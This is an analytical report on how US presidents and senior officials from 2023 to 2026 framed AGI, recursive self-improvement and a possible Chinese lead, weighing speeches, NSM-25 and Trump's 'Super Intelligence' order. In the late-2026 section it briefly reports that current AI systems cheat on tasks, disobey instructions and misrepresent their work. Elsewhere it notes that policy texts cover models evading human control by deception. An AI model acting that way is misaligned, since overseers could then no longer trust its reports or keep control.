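# What US presidents and senior officials have said about AGI and a Chinese lead in it, 2023–2026

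## AGI, the race with China, and how to read what officials say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Since 2023, senior officials under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have spoken of a race with China to build the most capable AI. Some of them name AGI as the goal, while others talk about chips, markets or weapons and don't mention AGI. It is harder to tell what they think would happen if China won, partly because people who invoke the race seldom say what would count as winning, as Axios observed in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* in September 2025.

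### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI vary, and officials rarely give one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called it a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition and several others. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the kind of test batteries psychologists use on people. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

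Whether AGI is already here depends on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult test to systems that researchers examined in 2025 and finds that they fail, because they know a great deal but are very poor at storing long-term memories. The same systems could have passed a looser test. So an official who warns that China must not reach AGI first may mean any of several kinds of system.

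In research, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, but a US official who has praised American "Super Intelligence" since late September 2026 may mean ordinary AI. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". He borrowed the term from researchers, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, but the order gives it a different meaning. Its definition, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever federal statute already calls AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. A spam filter would probably qualify. The order also started a 60-day process for drafting a new definition, though only Congress can change the statute, as the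 law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Why a small lead might matter a great deal

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine that surpassed us at all intellectual activities could design better machines than we can, because designing machines is one of those activities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In a fast takeoff, recursive self-improvement rapidly takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence, which could leave rivals unable to catch up with the leader.

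Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how strongly the process feeds on itself. Ord starts from a standard equation for the growth of an AI system's capability, *A*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how much present capability helps produce more of it. Suppose two countries progress along the same curve, with one always six months behind the other.

- If *r* is below 1, the lead wears away. With *r* = 0.5 and a start from nothing, the leader is four times as capable as the follower after one year and only about 1.2 times as capable after five.
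- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two never changes.
- If *r* is above 1, the curve heads for a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula gives infinite capability. With *r* = 1.5, the leader is 1.6 times as capable two years before that date, four times as capable six months before it, and 49 times as capable one month before it.

The delay is six months in every case. In the last case, the follower is never more than six months late but could still lose everything in that time.

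Ord expects something to stop the real process before it reaches infinity. He shows that growth of this shape requires the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor to shrink towards zero, which is difficult when a single training run can take three months or more.

There is little evidence on which case applies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviews that evidence using a related number, the returns to research effort, which has the same threshold at 1. It cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If the true value stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But limited computing power for experiments,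 tasks that are hard to automate, or a shortage of good data could slow it. AI's present usefulness in research also doesn't prove that AI can drive its own improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes research assistance from a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement, which it describes as uncertain.

Followers can also catch up by copying, hiring, stealing and buying from the leader. Chan and colleagues count such diffusion among the forces that could preserve a balance of power, and they cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. A lead may be permanent if it compounds faster than the technology spreads, but if the technology spreads faster, the follower catches up.

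### Four readings of a Chinese lead

Officials who expect China to pull ahead can draw quite different conclusions from that. None of the example sentences below is a real quotation.

On the **decisive reading**, whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage in power that the loser cannot overcome, as in the claim that the first country to build it will set the terms for everybody else for good. This reading usually assumes a fast takeoff or something close to one, because the winner has to turn its lead into power before the loser gets its own AGI. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect might tempt rivals to strike first.

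On the **existential reading**, survival is at stake. "If Beijing gets there before us, America as a free country is finished."

The **security-loss reading** is that falling behind would do serious military and intelligence harm, but the country could recover. For example, its networks might be exposed for five years while it caught up. Many past military technologies fit this pattern, such as the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested four years after the United States did.

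The **economic reading** concerns markets, standards and growth. On this view, if the world builds on Chinese models, American companies lose customers and China writes the rules. Officials who hold it often speak of the technology stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that countries and companies sell together. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan expressed this view when he told Axios that "the metric is market share".

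Officials' statements can fit more than one category. Krishnan also mentioned national security in the same conversation. A statement's category depends on what loss it describes and whether the loser could regain what was lost.

The word "existential" needs extra care because officials use it for two different dangers and seldom say which they mean. One is that the nation may lose its independence to a rival, and the other is that AI itself may destroy humanity, whoever builds it. If the danger is conquest, the remedy is to go faster than China, but if it is a machine that nobody can control, going faster makes it worse, even if America builds the machine. The two dangers are easy to confuse, as in a sentence such as "we cannot let China win the race to a technology that could end the human race." The AI Now Institute thinks confusing them has consequences, because talk of all-powerful AI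 feeds the idea of an arms race in which America must keep dangerous tools out of Chinese hands.

### Five questions for every speaker

The same five questions apply to every document, speech and speaker.

1. Does the speaker name AGI, or something like it?
2. What would the United States, or humanity, lose?
3. Could the loser recover it?
4. Is second place tolerable?
5. What cost or risk does the speaker accept to avoid it?

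Almost any American politician could say "we must win the AI race with China", and the sentence is compatible with all four readings without being evidence for any of them. It does not mention AGI. It also does not specify what the US would lose, so it gives no indication of whether the loss could be recovered. It implies that second place is bad, but so does any talk of winning a race. Nor does it commit the speaker to any sacrifice.

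The question of what a speaker would give up to win deserves the most attention. Someone who truly holds the decisive reading should be willing to give up a lot, such as chip revenue, good relations with allies, or some margin of safety, while a holder of the economic reading should not want to spend more on winning than the market is worth.

### How much weight a statement bears

A signed directive that many agencies have cleared is the strongest evidence of policy, because lawyers and rival departments have reviewed its wording and officials have to act on it. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, told three named White House advisers to draft an action plan with the economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies. A plan with that many drafters commits a government, but it is weaker evidence of what any one of them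 believes, since clearance tends to remove the sentences that somebody objected to, starting with the most striking.

A prepared speech comes closer to showing one person's views. The speaker chose the words in advance to be quoted, but also to suit the people in the room. An unscripted answer may be closer to what the speaker thinks, but the wording is looser and the questioner has framed the subject. A stray phrase in one such answer is weak evidence of the speaker's views, but it deserves much more weight if it recurs in five answers over a year.

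Social-media posts deserve the least weight, though they are good evidence of mood. Trump's posts about the renaming order show why. Arnold & Porter note that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. Yet on 8 October 2026 Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY". In November he posted that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, but he did not explain how or for whom, as IBTimes UK reported in *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

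Interviews with officials who have left office can be the frankest source on what they believed, because their statements are no longer binding and they no longer need clearance or have a negotiation to protect. But former officials still have a record to defend and sometimes a new employer.

All five kinds are imperfect evidence of belief. Officials addressing allies want them to buy American chips or stop selling equipment to China. Officials addressing Beijing may be bargaining, and it can help to sound either desperate to win or relaxed about losing. At home, the race is a useful argument for subsidies and new power stations and against regulation, which is why the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Officials also have voters to consider. Hindustan Times, in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, tied the new name to the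 public's souring view of AI and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

Some of these motives could lead officials to understate what they believe. A president who privately thought that the first country to build AGI would win everything would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because announcing it could provoke the other side to act before it lost. Silence about AGI is therefore also weak evidence of what a president believes. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against what the speaker's audience or allies wanted to hear.

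### Who held office

Biden was president until 20 January 2025, with Kamala Harris as vice president, Jake Sullivan as national security adviser and Ben Buchanan as special adviser on AI. Antony Blinken was secretary of state, Janet Yellen ran the Treasury, Lloyd Austin ran the Defense Department, and Avril Haines was director of national intelligence. Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Trump then took office with JD Vance as vice president. His cabinet began with Marco Rubio at State (and, from May 2025, also as acting national security adviser), Scott Bessent at the Treasury, Howard Lutnick at Commerce, Pete Hegseth at Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, and Tulsi Gabbard as director of national intelligence. In the White House, David Sacks became special adviser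 for AI and crypto, Krishnan worked under him as senior policy adviser for AI, and Michael Kratsios became the president's science adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took over as director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

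### AI in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time, between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same ten days. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they found it bad at software engineering. AI already does much of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They also report that today's systems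 sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was only 39 points below the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in the late-November ranking from Arena, a site where users vote blind between two answers, though it came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the Elo scale that Arena uses, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 times in 100. Arena measures what users like, which is a poor guide to military or research use, and its rankings don't show how many months separate the two countries.

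## President Biden, Vice President Harris and their cabinet in public, 2023 to January 2025

Biden and Harris discussed AI in six major speeches between September 2023 and January 2025. Neither used the term AGI in any of them. China and AI appeared in the same sentence only once, five days before they left office. They talked mostly about people misusing AI and about what it might do to rights and jobs.

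### Biden in the autumn of 2023

Biden discussed AI in only a few sentences of his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), delivered on 19 September. He wanted AI systems to be safe before companies released them, and people to "govern this technology, not the other way around". That phrase is the closest he came in these speeches to mentioning the danger of machines that nobody controls, and he didn't develop the idea. He also promised to work on the risks directly with other leaders, "including our competitors".

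Later in the speech, Biden talked about managing competition with China so that it didn't tip into conflict. He said he wanted "derisking, not decoupling", meaning that the US would reduce its dependence on China in sensitive areas without cutting off trade. He did not connect this to AI. He used the word "existential" for climate change, not AI, and called climate change a threat to all of humanity.

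On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main order on AI. In Harris and Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he went through its contents under five headings: safety and security, public trust, fundamental rights, consumers and workers, and American leadership.

Under the first heading, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents emergency powers over private industry. He compared the occasion to wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. He said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. He then explained that this meant telling the government about large systems in development and sharing the results of safety tests, which is a much weaker duty. The order itself required companies to report any model trained with more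 than $10^{26}$ computing operations, but they didn't need a licence to release one.

The order's definition of a risky model covers systems that could help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, could carry out powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control by deception. In his East Room remarks, Biden talked about weapons and hackers, both cases of people misusing AI, but not about systems that might escape control.

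Biden mentioned chips in one sentence, saying his administration had acted to keep the most advanced AI chips from "being used to undermine our national security". He almost certainly meant the export controls on China, but he named no country. He spent far longer on fraudsters who can clone a voice from a three-second recording, and he joked about watching a fake of himself. He also described plans for labelling AI-generated content, guidance to stop landlords and federal programmes from using biased software, and a report on how AI might affect the labour market.

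In 2023 the administration used "lead" to mean both being ahead in building AI and guiding other countries on rules for it. Harris, introducing Biden, said that American companies led the world in AI innovation and that America could build a global consensus as no other country could. Biden said that foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would "show the way". The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used both senses in its first sentence, which promised that America would lead in "seizing the promise and managing the risks". Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Glover notes in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, but by then it had produced the national security memorandum of October 2024.

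### Harris and the word "existential"

Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. She began her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with two catastrophic dangers: AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She didn't dispute the label, and said the threats were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

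Then she extended the word. Other threats were already causing harm, she said, and to many people these "also feel existential". She gave four cases, each as a question:

- A faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison for something he didn't do, and here she asked about his family.
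- A flood of AI-generated falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy.

Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) used that phrase in its headline.

There is a good case for Harris's wider use of "existential". The harms on her list were happening in 2023, while an AI-designed plague was a forecast, and a safety policy aimed only at the forecast would not have helped the man in prison. But the word is useful because it refers to losses nobody recovers from, and her wider use drops that meaning. A court can free a wrongly imprisoned man, and an insurer can reinstate a patient. These harms are terrible, and some of the damage may never be undone, but people survive who can try to repair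 it. Since Harris used one word for both kinds of loss, we can't tell from it whether she thought a given loss was permanent.

In both of the catastrophic dangers she acknowledged, people use AI as a weapon, which they could do with a system well short of AGI. Neither danger involves conquest by a rival or a machine that escapes human control.

She did not mention China, perhaps because the British had invited it to the summit and a Chinese vice-minister attended. She talked about common rules, and said that a technology with global impact "deserves global action". She was most critical of American companies, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some of them put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies.

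### Raimondo on keeping China behind

Raimondo, whose Commerce Department ran the export controls, was much blunter about China. She made her clearest public statement on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defence officials, politicians and contractors. She said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and could not let it catch up, so Washington would deny China America's most advanced technology. She added that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just under the legal limit and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would restrict its export the very next day. She acknowledged that chip executives in the audience were losing revenue, but told them national security mattered more.

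Raimondo's position was stronger than anything in the two presidential speeches of that autumn. She named the rival and what the US should deny it, and she was open about who would bear the cost. She was also speaking to a defence audience, which would have welcomed tough talk about China. She was concerned with advanced chips and the military uses of AI, and she didn't describe a finishing line that China might cross first. A lead of a couple of years that the country has to keep defending fits the security-loss reading well. Someone who holds the decisive reading could say the same things, but Raimondo gave no sign of holding it.

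### The United Nations again, September 2024

Biden had more to say about AI in his last speech to the General Assembly, on 24 September 2024. In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), he predicted that it would change "our ways of life, our ways of work, and our ways of war". The risks he listed included deepfakes, disinformation, novel pathogens and bioweapons. He admitted that nobody knew how the technology would evolve, and said there might well be no greater test of leadership than how governments dealt with it.

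Biden did say that countries and companies were racing "to uncertain frontiers", and that the effort to make AI safe had to be just as urgent. He treated the race as a problem, or at least as a reason to hurry with safety, and did not ask his listeners to care who won it. He also warned against letting AI give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. China would be an obvious example, but he didn't name it, and his concern was what a government does to its own people.

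As in 2023, he discussed China in another part of the speech, where he said that America was protecting its most advanced technologies "so they cannot be used against us or any of our partners". This is a limited security argument, since it concerns China's use of American technology and hardly covers what China might invent for itself.

Others at the same session used stronger language than Biden. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the rapid advance of technology, AI in particular, one of two existential threats, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. Biden's phrase was "profound risks", although he had used the word "existential" about the climate from the same podium a year earlier.

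### January 2025

Biden gave two farewell speeches in his last full week in office. In the first, on 13 January, he reviewed his foreign policy before diplomats at the State Department. Near the end he urged the next administration to continue his work on AI and climate change. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) found this choice somewhat surprising after a term dominated by wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

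In *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2025), Biden said of AI, "We are in the lead and we must stay in the lead." He argued that AI could reshape economies, governments, national security and whole societies, and that the United States and its closest allies had to lead to protect people's rights, safety and data. He added that America must not "offshore" AI as it once had computer chips.

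Biden's comparison with chips is the best clue in these speeches to how bad he thought it would be to fall behind in AI. America invented the semiconductor and then let much of the manufacturing move abroad, so it lost jobs and came to depend on foreign factories. But in the same speech Biden boasted of the money his administration had attracted to make advanced chips at home again, and two days later he said the factories and jobs were coming back. By his own account, the country had made a damaging mistake and was correcting it. If losing the lead in AI would be like losing the lead in chips, it would be an economic and security loss from which the country could recover. He may not have thought the comparison through, though. It was one sentence in a long speech, and he was talking about where the industry is located, not who builds the most capable system.

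He said that China wanted to dominate clean energy and its supply chains, and that the United States would "shape the global economy and the planet for decades to come" if it won that contest. None of the six speeches makes a comparable claim about the winner in AI. He again called climate change "the single greatest existential threat to humanity".

Biden gave his farewell address from the Oval Office on the evening of 15 January. The address, *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (2025), is mainly about power at home. He warned that an oligarchy was taking shape in America, and that a "tech-industrial complex" might become as dangerous as the military-industrial complex President Eisenhower had warned of in 1961. As part of this argument, he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time. He said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and way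 of life, and how the country protects itself.

Biden mentioned China only in the last of the passage's eight short sentences on AI: "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of A.I." By "lead" he meant building the technology, whereas in 2023 the word had often meant setting an example. The only reason he gave, at the start of the same sentence, was that America is "the Land of Liberty". Presumably he feared that a technology developed under Chinese leadership would serve an authoritarian government's purposes, but he didn't say this or explain what would happen if China led.

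In the same address, Biden was specific about the consequences of oligarchy. He said it "literally threatens our entire democracy" and named remedies, including tax reform and a ban on share trading by members of Congress. But he treated a Chinese lead in AI as something Americans would already agree was bad.

### The five questions

None of these speakers named AGI or described anything much like it. Biden spoke of AI growing more powerful and of uncertain frontiers, which could include AGI, but listeners didn't need to know about AGI to understand him.

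What Biden, Harris and their cabinet said America or humanity would lose depended on the source of the danger. They were detailed about misuse and careless deployment, citing lost privacy, biased decisions, fraud, disrupted jobs and, at the extreme, bioweapons. On China, Biden spoke of American technology being used against America and, only vaguely, of liberty, while Raimondo's concern was military.

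None of these officials said whether the United States could recover from a Chinese lead. The comparison with chips suggests that it could, and Raimondo's mention of a couple of years suggests that the gap can open or close, but both are inferences from remarks about something else. The phrases "must lead" and "cannot let them catch up" literally rule out second place, but Biden said much the same about clean energy in the same week.

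To keep the United States ahead, Raimondo accepted that American chipmakers would lose sales. Biden used emergency powers to make American companies disclose their safety tests, which added to the burden on the companies he wanted to stay ahead. Harris denied that there was a trade-off, calling it a "false choice" to say that a government could either protect the public or advance innovation. That choice is easier to reject when the country is comfortably ahead, as all three believed it was. None of them said which they would choose if China caught up.

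## The Biden national security memorandum of October 2024

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was the US government's first strategy for AI in national security, and it is the best evidence of what the Biden administration as a whole feared from falling behind. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, about a year after Executive Order 14110 had called for it. It is nearly 40 pages long and has 26 addressees, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks in it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented it the same day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He had more freedom than the memorandum's drafters, who had to satisfy many departments, and he spoke more openly about both China and the future of AI.

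### Progress, stakes and objectives

In section 1(e) of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) acknowledged that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but wrote that the forces behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating". He named four: "compounding" improvements in algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest in research, and larger sets of training data. He wrote that the current kind of AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

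That sentence leaves room for AGI, since a system that keeps getting more powerful and more general would presumably reach it eventually. But it gives no date or endpoint and doesn't suggest a fast takeoff. Its list of forces omits AI's own contribution to AI research. Caleb Withers went further in *Noteworthy* (2024), in which twelve researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum. He expected that by 2030 companies would train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, and he thought it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances.

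According to section 1(f), the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed" to use AI for national security and to keep American AI safe and trustworthy. The memorandum added that ceding the technological edge would "greatly harm" national security, undermine foreign policy, and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide.

These losses are serious, but they all come in degrees. An army can retake lost ground and eroded norms can recover, though Biden did not say whether either would happen. The danger he described was also gradual, and it came more from a slow American government than from a Chinese breakthrough. He was more specific in section 3.1(a), where he wrote that competitors were working hard to overcome America's head start and might soon put resources into research that American developers could not match without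 help from government policy.

Shaw overstates section 1(f) in summarizing it, adding that the loss of America's edge would also bolster authoritarianism worldwide and undermine democratic institutions. Those words come from section 1(c), where Biden was writing about the misuse of AI, not the consequences of a rival pulling ahead.

Biden gave the government three objectives, each with its own instructions:

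1. **Lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.** He made it a national security priority to bring in foreign AI experts. He also ordered officials to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and to protect AI companies from foreign spies.
2. **Put powerful AI to use in national security, with safeguards.** Agencies had to reform how they hire people and buy software. A companion framework banned some uses outright, such as removing humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.
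3. **Build international rules for AI.** The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for this, which had to include guidance on engaging with competitors.

Under the third objective, Biden wrote that America's success would depend on its leadership in developing global norms as well as on the preeminence of its technology. The weight he gave to norms suggests he did not think the first country to build AGI would win everything.

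### Words missing from the public text

The public text does not contain the words "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "China". The definitions that section 7 borrows from Executive Order 14110 don't include AGI or superintelligence either. Biden referred to "competitors", "adversaries" and "foreign states" without naming any country.

Officials spoke more openly in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the day before the release. One worried that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". Another said that frontier AI was about to shape geopolitical, military and intelligence competition, but neither official mentioned AGI.

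The definition of a "frontier AI model" matters more than the words the memorandum omits. Section 7 defines it as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. This standard is relative. A model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026, and there will always be a frontier, whatever the level of capability. Biden was therefore asking the United States to hold a position, and he described no endpoint that China might reach first. The reading that a lead would be decisive requires such an endpoint, or at least a level of capability at which rivals can no longer catch the leader.

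One passage, section 3.3(e)(i), touches on the idea behind a fast takeoff. In it, Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to arrange tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The testers had to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

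An AI that builds other AIs is a narrow version of recursive self-improvement, though the memorandum does not use that term. The new models would be dangerous, but they need not be better than the model that built them, and the text does not suggest that the process would accelerate. Biden also treated this ability as a hazard that testers should catch in American products before release, not as a way to gain an insurmountable lead. Drafters who expected it to give such a lead would surely have wanted American spies to look for it in Chinese laboratories. But in the public text, the instructions to the intelligence agencies are mostly about protecting American AI from theft and its supply chain from disruption.

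They may well have given that order in secret. NSM-25 has a classified annex, which covers "countering adversary use of AI" among other things. One of the officials on the press call said the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". If the memorandum contains a judgement about a Chinese lead, it is most likely in this annex, which the public can't read. The annex might include a scenario in which China automates AI research first, or it might not mention AGI at all. The absence of such a judgement from the public text is therefore much weaker evidence of what the administration believed than of what it was willing to publish.

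### Sullivan at the National Defense University

Sullivan was speaking to rising military and intelligence leaders who would have to carry out the memorandum. He wanted them to hurry, so he had a reason to sound alarmed.

He said that AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed of progress, its uncertain direction, and its development by private companies. To illustrate the speed, he said that by 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work on one. Four years later, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions.

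Sullivan reported two views of AI's uncertain future that he had heard in four years of conversations with scientists and company chiefs, but did not say which he shared. Some believed that AI's capabilities would keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and that this could happen "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had reached a plateau or soon would, or would at least slow considerably, and that applying existing systems would matter most.

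"Building on themselves" is the closest he came to describing recursive self-improvement. He went further than NSM-25, which includes the idea as one item on a list of tests, because he was describing a possible future for AI as a whole. He said that if the optimists about progress were right, AI might soon bring a technological change with few equals in history. He did not say what it would mean if China reached that point first.

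Sullivan concluded that he had to make the government "ready for every scenario along the spectrum", in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. This is sensible for someone who doesn't know what is coming, but it makes it hard to tell what his priorities were. An official could say the same whether he gave a fast takeoff a one-in-twenty chance or thought it more likely than not. Even the smaller chance might justify large sacrifices now if second place meant permanent defeat, but those sacrifices would be wasted if AI was about to plateau. Sullivan avoided this dilemma by choosing measures that make sense either way, such as visas for scientists, chip factories, power stations, counter-intelligence and faster purchasing.

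Sullivan's main warning was that America could fail to use the AI it had. He said its lead was not guaranteed, and that the country could have "the best team" and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". Rivals who deployed weaker models sooner could use them against American forces and allies. He added that AI could reduce or eliminate advantages America had built over decades in space and under the sea. The undersea advantage matters more than most because part of the nuclear deterrent depends on submarines staying hidden, though Sullivan didn't make that connection.

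Paul Scharre of CNAS used rough numbers to express the same fear. He said that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead "doesn't amount to much". The Pentagon would then be using AI at least three years older than the best that China had built. But the Chinese military also has to adopt AI, and Scharre did not estimate how long that takes.

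Sullivan's warning shows that he thought deployment mattered a great deal, but not how long he thought an advantage would last. It implies that the country with the best models can lose, which is compatible with the decisive reading. A leader who expected a fast takeoff would also worry about a slow Pentagon, because he would still have to turn better models into power before the rival caught up.

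Sullivan also said that there remained "a risk of strategic surprise", a phrase that NSM-25 uses in section 3(a), but he did not explain it. Defence officials use the term for a rival's sudden move or new capability that catches a country unprepared. The usual American examples are the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the United States recovered from both. A surprise involving AGI might be worse, but neither Sullivan nor NSM-25 suggested that the phrase referred to such a surprise.

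Late in the speech, Sullivan argued for talking to Beijing. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to a dialogue on AI risk, and experts from both governments had met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan said America should always be willing to discuss AI with China, to understand the risks better and "counter misperceptions". He added that the meetings had not reduced his concern that China was already using AI to repress its own people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of America and its allies. His willingness to talk is only weak evidence against the decisive reading, because someone who believed it might also want talks, if only to stop a frightened rival from striking first.

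### Would the lead be decisive?

In section 1(b) of NSM-25, Biden used the phrase "decisive edge" to describe what American institutions had sought in the past when they pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. These technologies gave real advantages, but rivals acquired all of them. The Soviet Union had nuclear submarines by the end of the 1950s, and Russia and China now run their own satellite navigation systems. If AI gives that kind of edge, the country that falls behind can expect to catch up.

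Section 3.1(a) is better evidence for a lasting loss. If competitors outspend American developers and nothing reverses this, the gap could keep widening. But Biden argued that government policy could prevent it. Sullivan's strongest claims were that the application of AI "will define the future" and that America would "win the competition for the 21st century". Such language was not specific to AI, since Biden said much the same about clean energy a few months later.

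The concern with theft, by contrast, suggests that a lead in AI would not be permanent if rivals could copy the models, unless the leader had already used its lead to do something irreversible. Biden devoted a subsection to foreign spying on AI companies, and he was especially worried about the weights of trained models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Janet Egan of CNAS said America's lead in computing power would become moot if adversaries stole the models.

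The trade-offs the administration accepted and refused are better evidence of its views than any of these phrases. Sullivan thought that the country might have to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of power within a few years or risk falling behind. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the whole country had only 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. Yet Sullivan wanted the new power to be clean, and Biden wanted faster permits consistent with his climate goals. If they had expected the loser of this race to lose for good, they would probably have accepted more gas-fired power. Companies could also still refuse to have their models tested before release, and agencies still had to protect privacy and civil rights.

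This restraint may also have other explanations. Officials believed that America was ahead, and Biden could not spend money that Congress had not approved. They also denied that caution had drawbacks. Sullivan argued that safety standards let agencies adopt AI faster because people hesitate to use what they don't trust, and he compared this with early railways, where trains sped up once there were safety standards. If he was right, the safeguards are not evidence of how much he would have sacrificed to stay ahead, but nobody made the same argument about clean power.

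The public statements are best read as warning of a loss to national security, though they also raise economic concerns. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called leadership in the most advanced models vital for national security "in coming years". She also compared AI with technologies that American companies had invented and commercialised, but that moved offshore for lack of public support. Biden made the same comparison between AI and chips in January 2025, when his government was already bringing chipmaking back. Sullivan described one loss, a commercial one, as hard to undo, though he did not call it impossible. He wanted America to offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure before they went too far down a road from which it would be "expensive and difficult to return".

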